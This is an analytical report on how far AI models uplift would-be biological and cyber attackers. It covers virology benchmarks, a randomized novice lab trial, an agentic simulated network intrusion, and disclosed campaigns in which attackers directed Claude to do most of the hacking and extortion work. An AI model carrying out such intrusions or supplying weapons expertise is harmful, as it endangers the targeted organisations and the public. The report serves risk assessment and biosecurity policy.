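AI may supply some parts of skill long before others. One part is book knowledge, which is anything people can write down, such as facts and procedures. Another is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. An attacker also has to manage a long project by deciding what to do next, noticing when a step has failed, and keeping people and supplies organised for months.

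Goldstein and Sastry distinguish between whether an AI system could help with a harmful task, how well it would help, and whether anyone uses it that way. Written tests can show that help is possible. Trials with people measure how much difference it makes, and investigations of real attacks reveal some of what attackers do. Biology has many written tests but only one large laboratory trial, while cybersecurity also has real attacks to study.

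### Written tests in virology

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it. Novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

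The score for novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments did written and computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Participants with access to several 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become better biologists.

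The models often did better alone than when novices were using them. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one, or ask a question that leads the model to a wrong answer. The tests don't capture all of this problem, because an expert wrote each question and had already picked out the details that matter. Someone whose experiment has failed has to notice those details before they can ask the model about them.

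### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence but used a harmless stand-in.

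Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

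Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the observed rates were much lower. At those rates, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

Four of the 77 participants succeeded, so the true success rate for similar people under the same conditions is unlikely to be above about 13%. AI from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, even with a free laboratory and no safeguards to block them.

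The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial together. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance of any benefit. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result. But it fits with the participants' progress, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

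An uplift of 1.4 per task could compound over a long project, but multiplying this average probably overstates the gain. Three independent tasks would give 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, while the same statistical model's direct estimate for the three core tasks was only 1.3.

Even the top of the interval is well below the fivefold uplift that forecasters consider alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found an uplift that large. That is only their opinion, and a smaller uplift could still matter if many more people made an attempt.

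The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and joining the tasks into a single project. But the participants could work only during the sessions and couldn't ask anybody for help, whereas a committed attacker could spend a year on the problem. Half of the participants came from biological fields and most were undergraduates, so they may have learned faster than the average person.

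### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The obvious explanation for the low success rate is that a chatbot can't teach manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a task helped more than reading about it. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that they often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate the two explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They went through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step that people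 could do entirely on a computer.

Hong's team recorded that 56 of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so about four in five appeared to have failed in the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the physical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

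If all 60 had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have substantially raised success at this task. That also makes the trial a poor guide to current models, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

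If open-weight models trail closed ones by well under a year, as most of the estimates suggest, anyone can now download a better model than the participants used.

### How much tacit knowledge still protects

Other SecureBio researchers go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on inexperience to stop novices, because they use the term “tacit knowledge” for very different skills. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks or months, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of practice. The researchers believe the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

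They have good evidence that these skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and around 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biological systems. The trial also supports them on one skill, growing cells. In the group without AI, 55% managed it, though Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. In the group with AI, 69% managed it, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

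However, most of those students had teachers, and an attacker working in secret may not. Few participants in the trial could complete the whole core sequence, though many could do one part of it. They had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about four full working weeks. Jia and colleagues could reply that more of them would have completed the sequence with more time, but nobody has tested this.

Tacit knowledge may matter most when an experiment fails. The Hindustan Times points out that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment went wrong and fix the next one. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists apparently got stuck on this kind of problem. Tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger barrier the more often a dangerous project would run into undocumented failures. Jia's argument is stronger for a known procedure that tolerates mistakes, and weaker for an unfamiliar or heavily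 modified pathogen.

AI doesn't yet seem reliable at this kind of judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point of a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often brought out knowledge they already had.

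The test is small, it comes from a company's own preprint, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only sensible one. Still, the result with hints suggests that models with this weakness would help experts more than beginners, because an experienced biologist could often supply the hint, while a novice wouldn't know what to say. There seems to be no published randomised trial of experts doing laboratory work with AI.

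OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces another test, with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI made it because the charts and images in older tests were chosen for scientific papers and may be much clearer than what people see in a laboratory. High scores on those tests could therefore exaggerate how well a model would handle a messy result.

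Robots might also make manual skill less necessary. In *ABC-Bench (2026)*, a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA, and all three attempts worked, though people set up the experiment and showed the model its error messages until the instructions ran. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that on the benchmark's other tasks, the best models matched or beat biologists with PhDs at well-documented procedures, but results were more mixed where the work took creativity. Three successes at one routine procedure don't establish that a robot could run a whole project, but they do mean that a novice's lack of manual skill may be a weaker safeguard wherever someone can buy or rent the equipment.

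### What developers report about 2026 models

Developers' assessments of newer models, such as Anthropic's assessment of its latest Fable model, are more worrying than the trial, but they rest on less direct evidence. In a written planning exercise reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors didn't consider even the best plans fully workable. Commercial interests could bias these results in either direction, because a company might overstate the danger to make its product look powerful and its safeguards necessary, or understate it to sell with fewer restrictions.

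No one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and there is no public record of attacks that could serve as evidence instead. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, buying materials for one or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent.

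### A simulated attack on a company network

For cyberattacks, going from advice to action is much easier because the model can do the work itself. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes expertise as almost the only limit on cyberweapons. If that's right, a model that supplies the expertise gives an attacker nearly everything they need.

AISI has tested this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

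With only ten attempts, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. It matters more that either version finished at all, because the task requires organisation as well as technical knowledge. The model has to keep track of what it has found, decide where to go next and recover from mistakes over many steps.

A 30% success rate would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying, since four independent attempts would give about a 76% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is good evidence that AI can replace a skilled attacker on a poorly monitored network, but not that it can do so on a network with active defenders.

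The models in AISI's test were also closed. The leading open-weight model of June 2026 performed about as well on AISI's simulated networks as a closed model from November 2025, and no model that old had finished the 32 steps. An attacker limited to open-weight models probably still needed more skill in mid-2026 than one who could get past a leading developer's safeguards.

### Attacks on real organisations

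In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go on to the next stage. They also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

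These people had some skill and knew what a successful attack looked like. AI saved them labour, which let a small team attack many organisations at once. Other cases are better evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise.

| Campaign | Who ran it | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Most of the work of the intrusions | Chose targets, built the system, approved major steps |
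| Data theft and extortion, disclosed August 2025 | One criminal, apparently | Much of the work of the intrusions, and help with ransom demands | Set the aims, directed the model, tried to collect the money |
| Ransomware sales, disclosed August 2025 | A seller with little apparent skill | Wrote technical parts that the seller seemed unable to write | Advertised and sold the product to other criminals |
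| Break-ins to firewalls, disclosed February 2026 | A person or small group with limited skill, according to Amazon | Planning and writing tools | Picked easy targets and gave up on harder ones |

The extortion campaign hit at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded \$500,000. Anthropic, which disclosed the case, thought this would previously have taken a team. The person selling ransomware charged between \$400 and \$1,200, so buyers with little money or skill could use it.

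The firewall case shows most clearly how AI helps unskilled attackers and the limits of that help. Amazon's security team found that the attackers had got into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic protection, but mostly failed against better defences and moved on. Amazon judged that AI had let them attack on a larger scale without making them more skilled.

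These cases are a biased sample because companies can report only the attackers they catch. Someone running an open-weight model offline is much harder to catch than someone with an Anthropic account, and the most capable attackers may also be the best at hiding. Anthropic and Amazon both sell AI and security services, so they have some interest in how people see the threat. None of the four campaigns caused mass harm, and none shows that an unskilled person could shut down a well-defended power grid.

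### Where AI replaces skill, and how to find out more

AI already replaces much of the labour of a cyberattack and, against weakly protected organisations, a good part of the expertise. People still choose the targets and the purpose, which takes little training. There is no public evidence that a novice with AI can match a skilled team against the best-defended systems. Researchers could test this by having people without security training use a current model to attack a simulated network monitored by defenders, and comparing their results with those of professionals working without AI.

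In biology, AI has largely removed the need to find and understand written information, and 2026 models are better at planning than those in the trial. It is much less clear that they replace practical skill or the judgement to rescue a failing project. The need for that skill and judgement probably holds back most lone novices, but a government shouldn't count on it to stop people with some laboratory training, who already have the basic skills and can ask better questions.

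There is least evidence for chemistry, where no comparable laboratory trial seems to have been published. A trained chemist can often follow a recipe, so good written advice might help more in chemistry than in biology, which makes the controls on precursors more important.

A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would do most to settle the question for biology, provided that more people could succeed. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs roughly this many people:

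$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as before. But if participants had enough time for 30% to succeed without AI, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. Running the trial for several months would therefore probably be a better use of money than recruiting hundreds more novices for eight weeks.

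The trial should include both novices and people with a year or two of laboratory experience. It should compare access to the internet alone with access to a leading closed model, with its safeguards off, and access to the best open-weight model. Participants would have to plan and complete a whole project with a harmless organism, including deciding what to order and how to deal with failures. If novices using the open-weight model succeeded several times as often as novices without AI, lack of skill would no longer be much protection, and the case for mandatory DNA screening would become urgent. If only the experienced group improved, governments would have more reason to worry about insiders and trained recruits than about people without training.
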